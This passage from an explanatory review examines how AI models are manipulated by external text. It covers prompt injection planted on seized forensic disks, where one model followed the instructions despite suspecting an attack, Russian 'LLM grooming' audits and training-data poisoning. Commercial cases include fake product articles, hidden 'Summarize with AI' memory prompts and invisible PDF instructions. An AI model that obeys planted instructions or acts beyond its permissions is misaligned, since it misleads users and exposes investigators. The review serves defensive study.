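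The study also concludes that the models, unlike people, did not rate an assault victim less favorably if she had first consented to intimacy and then withdrawn her consent. The evidence for this is very limited, because only the two ChatGPT versions rated both this victim and one who had never consented, and they gave each victim the maximum score of 9. Liu calls for more scenarios and a larger dataset.

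### Text planted on a seized device

Irrelevant details usually enter a case by accident, but a suspect may have had months to choose what the police will find on a seized phone or computer. Forensic examiners have long dealt with forged and hidden files, and using a language model adds the risk of prompt injection.

In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (October 2026) used invented evidence to show that text planted on a seized disk can mislead an AI model searching it. They ran a small open model, Gemma 4 12B, on the examiner's computer and had it search a copy of the disk. In the first of three demonstrations, the model reported that the disk held no photographs of rhinoceroses, although there were two, because planted text had led it to misidentify them. In the other two, planted text led the model to save a false warning on the examiner's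 computer and to contact an outside address, which could alert a suspect.

The first result arose partly because the software passed the model only text, so the model couldn't look at the photographs that would have exposed the false claim. When the researchers gave two models access to the images, one noticed the contradiction. The original answer also mentioned the planted text, so an attentive examiner could have checked it. But an examiner who asks an assistant to search thousands of files may not check, since people often use assistants to save that effort.

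In the third demonstration, the model considered in its written reasoning that the text might be an attack, but followed it anyway. It behaved like the judge models that found the right answer and then deferred to an expert's false note.

These are proofs of concept, each based on a single run, and do not show how often such attacks would work. Some of the attacks also succeeded on other small open models, but they succeeded less often on larger models. Many attempts failed because the model never opened the planted file. The attacks on the computer and the network required the examiner to give the model permission to save files or go online. Breitinger and colleagues did not test commercial forensic products. They also cite a study in which eight models reviewed a piece of software. False comments claiming that someone had already checked the software did not significantly change the models'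 verdicts.

Detecting hidden instructions would solve only part of the problem. A forged message can mislead a model the same way it misleads a person, even if it contains no instructions, so filters that look for instructions would miss it.

### From interview to charge

In the United States, companies already sell software that drafts charges and prosecution memos, and Pulvino and colleagues quote one company's promise to turn a day's work into an hour. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 policing tasks in England and Wales that language models could take on within five years. Many are already in trials or early tests. The tasks include summarising intelligence reports, picking out important moments in body-camera video, transcribing and translating interviews, writing witness statements and drafting the police report that informs a charging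 decision.

Several of these tasks can follow one another in a single case. A model might transcribe a recorded interview and then rewrite the transcript as a chronological statement. Another tool might then compare the statement with those of other witnesses and list the passages that support each other. For more serious offences, the Crown Prosecution Service decides whether the evidence offers a realistic prospect of conviction. If its lawyers rely on the statement, they may not notice a hesitation that the model removed when it reordered the interview.

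Calder and colleagues explain how either side could benefit if a model wrongly adds a detail to a witness statement. The addition may make a weak case look strong enough for a charge. In a strong case, the defence may discover the addition and use it to cast doubt on a truthful witness.

A tool that lists only corroborating passages would also produce selective evidence, because it would leave out the points on which the witnesses disagree. If the same model had written all the statements, it might have worded them similarly, which could make the witnesses seem to agree more than they did in their interviews.

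A trial may not correct these errors. More than 90% of criminal cases in England and Wales end in a magistrates' court, where there is no jury. The same magistrates or district judge decide whether evidence is admissible and whether the defendant is guilty. If they exclude an unreliable statement during the trial, they must disregard something they have already read. Rassin's experiment suggests that judges may not always be able to do this.

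Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, has tested a tool that writes witness statements. Evaluators interviewed its users and compared its statements with ones written by people. But the two sets came from different witness interviews, so the comparison couldn't show whether the tool had made any witness sound more certain than a human writer would have.

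## Audits of public chatbots on political questions

Most of the experiments so far gave models material that researchers had written or selected. Audits test chatbots as the public uses them, with whatever the chatbots' own searches find. Auditors choose claims they have fact-checked and ask several chatbots about each one in several wordings. They then record whether each answer repeated, rejected or avoided the claim, and usually which sites it cited.

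Each of these choices affects the rate of bad answers. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) tested six models on the American elections. It used 15 ordinary questions about when, where and how to vote, and five for each state about past controversies or disputed claims. A chatbot could do well on the first set and badly on the second, so an overall score would depend on the mix. Many other audits use only claims that have already spread and been debunked, so they measure how chatbots handle hard cases, not how often chatbots mislead people in general.

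Audit results can also depend on who or what scores the answers. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian benchmark that tested 60 models on 75 questions in neutral, biased and manipulative wordings. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the answers, and Claude models took the top places. Disinformation experts checked the scoring, but Opus may still have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own.

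### A third of answers, or one in twenty

The best-known dispute over such rates concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that look like independent news outlets but republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts. The network began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French government agency, attributes it to a company in occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that it published 3.6 million articles a year, but the network's main English site had only about 955 visitors a month.

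The network published so much text for so few readers that the nonprofit suspected the text was meant for software. It called the tactic "LLM grooming". The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* defines the term as mass-producing and duplicating false narratives online to manipulate the output of language models. Because the definition depends on intent, a campaign can count as grooming even if it fails to change that output.

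In March 2025, NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* reported that the tactic was working. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false claims from the network. It gave each chatbot three prompts per claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. Some of these requests included attempts to get round the chatbots' safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% rebutted it and 18.2% did neither. Links to the network's false stories appeared in 56 answers.

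Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a journal of Harvard's Kennedy School. On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran four sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, collecting 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three covered well-known claims, such as that NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites.

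Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, four of them to support the claim. Most of the rest called the claim unverified or connected it with disinformation, but ten presented the network's story as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one warned that the site itself was known for disinformation.

### Why the two rates differ

Wording probably explains most of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions and requested a yes or no, while a third of NewsGuard's prompts asked for misinformation. *Fact check* (Walter and Muros, 2025), an article for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, reports an unpublished NewsGuard finding that about 16% of answers to neutral or leading questions were wrong. If that rate holds for the 300 such answers in NewsGuard's audit, the malicious prompts must have produced misinformation about 69% of the time. Helping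 a propagandist write an article is a real problem, but it differs from misleading a reader who wants to know what happened.

Two audits of the same claim show the effect of wording. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that had never happened. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media app, was never available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned the app, and none of the 32 answers they received cited a Pravda site.

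The two audits also coded caveats differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation. This criticism is partly unfair, because NewsGuard's published rules classify as a rebuttal any answer that identifies misinformation.

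Counting answers with disclaimers probably made only a modest difference. *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, a summary by the human rights organisation BHRRC, gives separate counts from an earlier NewsGuard audit. Of 570 answers, 152 repeated a false claim outright and 29 did so with a disclaimer. Excluding those 29 lowers the rate from 32% to 27%. The same proportional cut would lower the 16% for neutral and leading questions to about 13%, still well above 5%.

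The rest of the gap could come from the leading questions, the choice of chatbots or the date. NewsGuard tested six chatbots that the other audit left out and didn't publish results for each one, so nobody can compare results for the four chatbots that both audits tested. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, so a search for one of the claims NewsGuard tested could by then find the debunking. Their three easier questions explain very little of the gap, because even if all 21 false answers came from the other ten questions, the rate on those would be only 6.6%.

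The audits differ much less on how often the Pravda network's pages appear. NewsGuard found links to them in 12% of answers. Alyukov and colleagues found them in 8%, or 11% if the three well-known claims, which drew no Pravda links, are excluded. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech news report, mentions a test by the German broadcaster NDR in which chatbots cited the network for two of 30 questions.

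Repeating a question usually produced the same result, so the 416 answers contain less information than their number suggests. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 Pravda citations, all on four questions, and on three of those it cited the network in every session. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers without citing the network, so most of the false answers in this audit can't be traced to a visible Pravda link.

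### Gaps in reliable coverage

Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", topics that reliable sources barely cover. When a chatbot searches for such a topic, it may find little except the sites that invented or spread the story. No chatbot cited Pravda when asked whether American laboratories were developing biological weapons in Ukraine, a claim that journalists have widely debunked. When the question named Armenia instead, Copilot cited Pravda all eight times.

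Obscurity alone wasn't enough, however. Two of the five obscure questions and three of the five from NewsGuard drew no Pravda citations.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that a successful grooming campaign would affect answers to all kinds of question, not just narrow ones. This is the weakest step in their argument. A flood of articles should have most effect on topics with no competing coverage, so a false answer may require both a gap in coverage and someone to fill it. They reply that a network deliberately exploiting gaps would concentrate on niche stories, whereas Pravda translates everything it can find. That counts against careful targeting, but a network that republishes everything will fill many gaps anyway. *Talking points*, an ISD investigation by Maristany de las Casas (2025), even describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids.

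NewsGuard's explanation is similar. Crovitz, one of its chief executives, blamed these gaps in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* (2024). NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025), published two months after the Harvard study, doesn't answer the study's criticisms. In it, the other chief executive, Steven Brill, describes the network as filling "an information void" with about 18,000 articles on each of its false claims. That average appears to come from dividing 3.6 million articles by the 207 false claims NewsGuard had counted, which would be right only if every article repeated one of them. The release also promotes data that NewsGuard licenses to technology companies, so the company has a commercial interest in the problem.

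Rates are far higher when all the questions are about such gaps. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets hardly mentioned. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims, and about 70% of them repeated the claim, including some that attributed it to Russia and cast doubt on it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about 34% of its 128 answers. For Claude, the figures were 28% and about 20%.

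One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Across eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from stating flatly that Russia had taken it to saying there was no evidence for this. NewsGuard's 2025 total is only large enough for one answer from each chatbot to each wording, so an individual result could easily have been different.

### From the web to the training data

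Investigators have thoroughly documented the network's existence and scale, and the citations show that its pages reach the search results chatbots use. It is harder to establish whether its text reaches the training data, where a developer could not simply block it later.

In April 2026, *Pravda in the pipeline*, a report by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as a source of training text. It found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in the archive by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly release of the archive adds roughly 2 billion pages, so the Pravda pages are a tiny share of the total, but they could be a large share of everything written about an obscure claim.

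Developers filter Common Crawl before training, so a page in the archive may never reach a model. DFRLab therefore gave an older open model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. The article repeated a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The same test recovered nothing from a website belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from that site.

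This test could not cover the Pravda network, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. DFRLab's claim that propaganda has already compromised training data is therefore well supported for RT's text in one old model, but not for Pravda's text in any model. A model that can recite an article from its first sentence also may not endorse the article's claim when a user asks about it, since it may have learned from articles that debunk the claim too.

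### Whether the campaign changed the answers

Some answers clearly relied on the network. When NewsGuard asked whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump, one chatbot said they reportedly had and cited an article on a Pravda site. But the network copies stories from elsewhere, so the chatbot might have found the same false claim on another site if Pravda had never existed.

NewsGuard's results on other subjects suggest how high the rate might be without the network. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots on false claims about controversial news in general. Walter and Muros describe a January 2025 test, not limited to pro-Russian claims, in which chatbots confirmed just over a quarter of the falsehoods. The claims differ between audits, so subtracting one rate from another would not measure the network's influence.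 But if chatbots accept roughly a quarter of false claims anyway, a rate of one third on Pravda's claims is weak evidence that Pravda's flooding of the web made the chatbots worse.

A rise over time is also hard to interpret. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that the free version of Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 15% of its answers to typical users in April 2026, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier NewsGuard audits, it had cited such media in 4% of answers to similar prompts. The network had grown in the meantime to almost 300 active sites. However, the 15% is three answers out of 20, and the claims tested were new. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a group that audits algorithms, told NewsGuard that media coverage of the network could have pushed its sites up the search rankings, which may have helped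 chatbots find them.

GDI came closest to a direct test. It asked Claude the same questions with and without a block on 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block, and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Removing the sites did not appear to correct the answers, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect, and other pages could still quote the same Russian ministry.

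The British think tank Demos studied a different operation in research that is sometimes cited alongside these audits. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, Nilsson-Julien's July 2026 report for Euronews, describes how Demos tested chatbots on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and questioned five models in English, French and German, collecting 3,000 answers, according to *AI Manipulation*, a page by Miller, one of the researchers.

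The models endorsed the foundation's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of a debate in 16.6% of the answers, rejected or debunked false claims in 52%, and discussed the topic without revealing the connection to a sanctioned source in 30.9%. The 16.6% can't be compared with the 5% or the 33.6%, because treating a claim as debatable is a looser test than confirming it. OpenAI objected that Demos had used a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral drew a similar distinction between its raw model and its finished product. The results may therefore not apply to the chatbots most people use.

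flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a sharply critical blog post, accepts that models play along with leading questions about made-up stories but rejects the leap from there to deliberate rigging by Russia. There is better evidence of intent elsewhere. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian organisation. The plans included reference websites intended for AI training data and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. They show what this agency hoped to achieve, not what the Pravda network did or whether any chatbot's answers changed.

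### Loaded questions in Persian

A user's wording can affect which sources a chatbot finds as well as how it answers. Factnameh's *How five AI models source Iran-related information in Persian*, a joint study with the research group Gazzetta, tested Mistral, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.1, all with web search on. Native Persian speakers prepared questions on six topics, including protests, the nuclear programme and the hijab. Each topic had six wordings: one neutral, one about the future, two using the language of the state or the opposition, and two asking the model to check a claim from either side. A smaller set in English, included for comparison, brought the total to 240 prompts.

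ChatGPT and Claude generally examined a loaded premise, while the other three chatbots often adopted it. If a question used official terms such as "sedition", those three chatbots' answers tended to repeat the terms, follow the government's account of causes and cite sources that fitted it. Gemini's answers changed most sharply. They were strongly critical when the question used neutral or opposition wording, but often used the state's language when the question contained it.

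The chatbots also cited different sources. State-aligned outlets made up 2% of ChatGPT's citations and 16% of both DeepSeek's and Mistral's. Exiled Persian media made up 20% of Gemini's citations, 18% of DeepSeek's and 17% of Mistral's, but only 3% of Claude's, which relied more on human rights organisations and research. Because the two sides use different words for the same events, a single search for a loaded phrase can lead to one side's press. This may be why wording mattered so much here but so little in the earlier fact-checking experiment, where slanted searches ran on a fixed collection that still contained the decisive evidence.

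The link between tone and sources comes partly from the scoring. The researchers gave each answer one score for political alignment, and heavy reliance on state sources could itself earn a "state-aligned" score. Tone and sources would then seem to change together even if the answer's wording barely changed. The study also did not score accuracy, so an answer that departs from the state's language may be more reliable or only more critical.

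Factnameh calls the study a pilot and claims no statistical certainty. The results for Mistral are the least reliable because a technical problem forced the researchers to switch Mistral models partway through.

### What users really ask

These audits don't measure how often an ordinary user gets a false answer, because the auditors wrote the questions. NewsGuard's 33.6% figure gives malicious, neutral and leading requests equal weight. If the rates were 69% for malicious requests and 16% for the rest, and one request in a hundred were malicious, users would get false answers about 16.5% of the time. Even that estimate would hold only if every request were about the 15 claims NewsGuard tested, and few people ask about claims such as Zelensky buying Hitler's mountain retreat.

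The American Sunlight Project estimated that chatbots give users in the European Union 500,000 or more "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month. It combined a survey of how many people get news from chatbots with the popularity of Ukraine in Google searches and an estimate of answers per visit. The figure is rough because people may not ask chatbots about the topics they search for on Google. It also doesn't measure how many people were misled, since an answer can draw on a Russian source without being false.

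Records of web traffic offer firmer evidence that people see these links. 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*, a Ukrainian news article, reports at least 300,000 visits from chatbots to sanctioned Russian state and pro-Kremlin sites in the last quarter of 2025. Claude accounted for nearly a tenth of referrals to one Pravda site. But traffic records don't include the chatbots' answers, and some visitors may have followed a link from an answer that debunked the linked story. The companies that run the chatbots have records of those answers, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots.

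## Reports of commercial manipulation of live assistants

Chatbots now send businesses enough customers that a favourable mention is worth paying for. The analytics firm Similarweb, cited in Mint's *How businesses are manipulating ChatGPT results*, counted more than 230 million visits from chatbot links to other websites in September 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. The article reports that a growing number of small and midsize firms pay for good mentions. In 2026, journalists at the BBC and at China's state broadcaster showed how easily invented claims could reach live assistants, and other investigators found real companies trying to influence the answers.

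### A hot-dog champion

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, heard from a search specialist that companies were changing chatbots' answers just by publishing articles on their own websites. He tried it himself in February 2026, spending 20 minutes writing "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his little-visited personal site. The page ranked him first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. He said in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a Scientific American podcast, that the ranking also included invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to appear.

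Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google copied the page almost word for word in its Gemini app and in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. Claude didn't repeat the claim, but it is unclear whether Claude had rejected the page or not yet found it.

The false answer did not last. When Gizmodo asked again later, Google answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT made up a list of hypothetical champions and, when pressed, described Germain's title as fake news. By then, many articles had explained the hoax, so a search would have found the correction along with the claim. Google later tightened its policy on such manipulation, according to ForkLog's *Google Intensifies Efforts Against AI Search Manipulation*.

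Germain had also written a less famous made-up story about traffic police who were brilliant at hula-hooping. When Pierre-Louis searched for them during the podcast interview, Google's AI Overview still presented them as real, describing a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directed traffic with hoops. Google may therefore have corrected the hot-dog answer more because of the publicity than because it had generally improved how it checked sources.

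Germain had picked a subject that nobody else wrote about, an extreme case of the gaps in reliable coverage that make political falsehoods easier to spread. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take his title with a false article about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain. He suspects that he was helped by a few blog posts and by his BBC article, which repeated the claim while explaining that it was false. If he is right, even a little competing text was enough to keep a second false article from changing the chatbot's answer, though one failed attempt can't establish this.

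Germain also found answers that helped real companies. One repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies had no side effects. Others, about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and firms that sell gold-backed retirement accounts, came directly from press releases for the companies they recommended. These examples matter more than the hot dog example because following the advice could harm someone's health or finances, but they don't show how common such answers are. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post, with the company ranked first, in about 44% of cases. He doesn't name the study, so the figure is hard to check.

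### An invented wristband

The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV exposes dishonest business practices in a live programme every year on 15 March, World Consumer Rights Day. The 2026 programme covered generative engine optimization (GEO). Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, which carries CCTV's own text, describes how an industry insider bought a GEO program from an online shop and gave it details of the Apollo-9, a smart wristband he had made up. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with invented customer feedback, and posted two of them to his social media accounts.

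Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model what the Apollo-9 was like. The model praised its "quantum-entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level" battery life, both nonsense from the articles, and recommended it for older users. He then had the program publish eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review" over three days. When he asked for a health wristband recommendation without naming a product, two models listed the Apollo-9 near the top.

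The answer to the open question is much stronger evidence than the answer about the Apollo-9 by name. Because the product is imaginary, a model that searches for its name will find only the advertising. A request for any good wristband also brings up real products with real reviews, and the Apollo-9 still did well against them. The articles clearly caused the recommendations, because no model would have named the product without them. But CCTV did not identify the models or say how many it tried, so the two that recommended the wristband could be two out of two or two out of ten.

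Reports of the broadcast are less careful. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* in China Daily, merges the two tests by saying that two models recommended the wristband within hours. China Media Project, a research group that monitors Chinese media, says the method embeds hidden instructions, although anyone could read the articles in CCTV's demonstration. It also says the broadcast was part of a wider official campaign about "AI poisoning", which gave the state broadcaster a reason to make the danger look dramatic. However, an earlier test had a similar result. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao's *GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机* (2026) reported in February that a journalist had promoted an imaginary smart cup with a brand name that sounds like "all fake" in Chinese. Within hours, several assistants recommended it, and the answers included a made-up shop price.

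Some users still received recommendations for the Apollo-9 the day after the broadcast, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). By 19 March, most chatbots described it as fictitious. ByteDance told China Daily that its chatbot Doubao was unaffected by such systems, while Alibaba replied that they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's reply does not address the problem, because false search results can change an answer without changing the model.

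### Prices and promises

Planting such articles is cheap. The head of the company behind the GEO program, identified only as Li, told CCTV that websites charge a few tens of yuan to publish one. Even at 90 yuan each, 11 articles would cost less than 1,000 yuan (about $145). China Media Project cites prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765) for three months of a GEO service on Chinese shopping sites. KrASIA's *GEO or gimmick?* reports that agencies usually charge by the keyword or question, with prices from several thousand to 100,000 yuan, and typically place 40 to 50 articles before any results appear.

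Li admitted the practice was bad but said every business wants to do it while hoping its rivals won't. The invented skincare brands in the simulated shops faced the same incentive. Li also said a client that couldn't improve its own position could pay to damage a competitor's.

One seller told CCTV that his company had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any platform, but that he had to keep publishing because the models changed every week. The Star describes a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month package. The seller posted AI-written articles through thousands of accounts, and during those months the manufacturer appeared first when users asked various assistants to recommend a boiler brand. This case is a better guide to ordinary business than the one with an imaginary wristband, but nobody has published how often the manufacturer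 appeared first before it paid.

Sellers usually offer weak proof that a campaign worked. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) explains that a seller asks an assistant the client's question before the campaign, when the brand is missing from the answer, and again afterwards. If the brand now appears with the desired description, the seller has delivered the basic service. If a brand already appeared in 30% of answers, a campaign with no effect would pass this test 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). It would pass 58% of the time if the seller could ask up to five times afterwards and needed only one mention. The test is more informative for brands that assistants almost never mention, and many clients are small or new brands of this kind.

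Some people in the trade admit that its results are hard to prove. Chen Mo, who ran a generative engine optimization (GEO) agency, told KrASIA that one client appeared consistently in his own tests, but the client saw only competitors on another device. He found it hard to prove that any result came from his work, and has since scaled the business back. Liu Xun, the head of a Chinese AI search company, said that nobody could measure the effect on sales.

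The size of the industry is uncertain. The Star cites an estimate by iiMedia Research that GEO in China was worth almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025. Caixin Global cites a forecast by Global Info Research that the GEO market will grow by 33% a year to reach $7.3 billion in 2031. That growth rate implies a market of about $1.3 billion in 2025, about a quarter of iiMedia's figure for China alone. The two firms may define the market differently, and neither figure measures whether GEO worked for its buyers.

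The trade continued after the broadcast. Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the exposure had made the trade better known, and that sellers who used to offer to influence models' answers now more often advertised "source management" or more accurate knowledge of a brand.

### Buttons that leave a note

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some companies were manipulating assistants through the "Summarize with AI" buttons found on many websites, a method that doesn't depend on search results. These buttons open the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. The companies had added a second request to the link, not disclosed on the button, asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

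Microsoft's security researchers found these links by searching 60 days of email traffic for web addresses that lead to AI assistants. They identified over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The links could open Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity or Grok. The researchers traced the practice to free software that its makers advertised as a way to get more citations from AI.

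A stored note can influence an assistant for longer than a rewritten product listing, which can affect an answer only if the assistant finds it again for each new question. A note saved from one click can enter every later conversation, including ones where the company's page would never appear in the search results. The assistant may also treat the note as the user's own preference. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance director clicks a summary button, forgets about it, and weeks later asks the assistant which cloud provider to choose. The assistant recommends the company in the note. Deleting the note would solve the problem, but the director would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

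Microsoft counted manipulation attempts but did not measure their effects. Its researchers used a made-up website to show that a link could make an assistant save a note naming the site as a trusted source. They did not report how many people clicked the real links, how many assistants saved a note or whether any recommendations changed. They say results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The harms they describe, such as a business losing its reserves on cryptocurrency after biased advice, are hypothetical.

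The trivia experiments with a "verified source" give some reason for concern, but those notes stated a particular wrong answer, whereas most of these prompts only vouched for a company. The most aggressive prompts tried to store whole paragraphs of advertising, which would give an assistant much more to repeat. Asking the same questions with and without the stored note would show how much the note changes the answers.

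The count of 31 companies also leaves out any whose links appeared only on web pages, because the search covered links in emails. Microsoft sells software that detects such links, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but it has published enough examples to leave little doubt that companies are trying to manipulate assistants.

### Messages for investors

In August 2026, Caixin Global reported that listed companies, their public relations firms and sellers of generative engine optimization (GEO) meet before earnings announcements to plan what AI will tell investors. The sellers check how assistants answer likely questions, write articles that support the company's preferred account, and place them where assistants look for information. The service costs about 50,000 yuan a quarter or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month. Companies use it to make bad news about themselves less visible and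 sometimes to spread damaging claims about competitors.

The description comes from an executive at a leading GEO firm, who knows the business but also profits from making it sound effective. The sellers guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask an AI about the results will see the tailored version. They have no obvious way to check this, because they can test their own questions but can't see what investors ask or which answers they get. The method would probably work better for a small company that few people write about, since a large company also has official filings, news reports and analysts' notes that compete with the planted articles.

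The company RWA.io published a PDF report on its own business, tokenized deposits, which are bank deposits recorded as digital tokens. Turrin writes in *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack* that the cover and page 9 contained invisible instructions, written in transparent text, for AI models to present RWA.io as the leading platform. Pilsoo Kim, a researcher at a Korean payments institute, noticed them when he converted the file to plain text. RWA.io's chief executive said that the company had not known about the hidden text but accepted responsibility and was looking for its source. Turrin blames an outside editor or designer, without direct evidence.

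Turrin gave the file to four assistants and asked for the recommended solution or leading source in the field. SuperGrok and ChatGPT named RWA.io. Gemini named a different company. Claude also named RWA.io but warned that the file contained hidden instructions to promote it. Turrin concludes that the hidden text deceived two of the four. This is reasonable if a clear warning counts as resistance, but three of the four named the company it promoted.

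The test can't show that the hidden text produced those answers. Turrin asked each assistant only once, using a question that closely matched the hidden text's wording, and did not mention testing the report without that text. An assistant relying only on RWA.io's own report might name RWA.io even without the hidden text. Claude's warning is the clearest sign that at least one assistant had processed the text.

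### Different methods, different evidence

The five campaigns and tests used different kinds of influence, and the evidence that each one worked varies just as much.

| Case | Kind of influence | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-dog ranking | One invented fact | ChatGPT and Google repeated it within a day |
| Apollo-9 wristband | Invented facts, fake experts and many articles from one source | Two unnamed models recommended it |
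| "Summarize with AI" links | An instruction to store an authority cue | A demonstration that a note can be saved |
| Earnings announcements | Selective evidence | A seller's guarantee |
| Bank deposits report | Hidden instructions | Three of four assistants named the company, with no clean copy for comparison |

An assistant can ignore hidden instructions if it notices them, but false articles look like ordinary evidence. A model could easily mistake the 11 articles about the Apollo-9 wristband for independent reviews. Fact-checking would expose the false claims about the wristband, but not a careful campaign of selective articles before an earnings announcement.

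Together, the cases leave little doubt that manipulating live assistants is possible and cheap, and that real companies attempt it, but they don't show how often it succeeds. The clearest successes involved things that did not exist, so the articles must have caused the answers, but there was little or no contrary evidence for them to outweigh. Contrary evidence often exists in the cases with real companies, but nobody has shown what the assistants would have answered without the campaign.

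Failures also rarely become news. Notopoulos's attempt is known mainly because it followed a famous success, and GEO sellers have no reason to publish campaigns that didn't work. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) is one of the few reports to include failures. Researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly had no such effect.

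Successful manipulation can also go unreported. Germain and CCTV's insider revealed their own fabrications, and someone found the text in the bank report only because they happened to convert the file. A company that places plausible articles about a real product leaves no such obvious trace, and a customer who buys a slightly worse boiler may never find out why the assistant recommended it.

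## Safeguards and how well they work in tests

A customer who never learns why an assistant recommended a boiler can't correct for whatever swayed the recommendation, so the people who build the assistant, choose its documents or check its answers have to do it. Of the several safeguards researchers have tested for them, most reduce one kind of influence and do little about the others. Nearly all have drawbacks, such as losing information or demoting honest sellers by mistake.

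### Withholding the source

The simplest safeguard is to remove the author's name, title or nationality before the model reads the text, so that these labels can't sway it. AlphaGalileo's copy of the University of Zurich press release on the nationality experiment, *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*, lists this first in its advice to users.

Hiding source labels prevents the model from giving a reliable source the weight it deserves. For one small model in Mammen and colleagues' experiment, physicians' endorsements would raise accuracy on medical questions only if the physicians were right more than 48% of the time. If they were right 80% of the time, hiding their endorsements would lower the model's accuracy by about 23 percentage points. If fake physicians brought the share of correct endorsements down to 40%, hiding them would raise accuracy by about 6 points. Hiding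 labels is therefore best when they carry no information or anyone can fake them.

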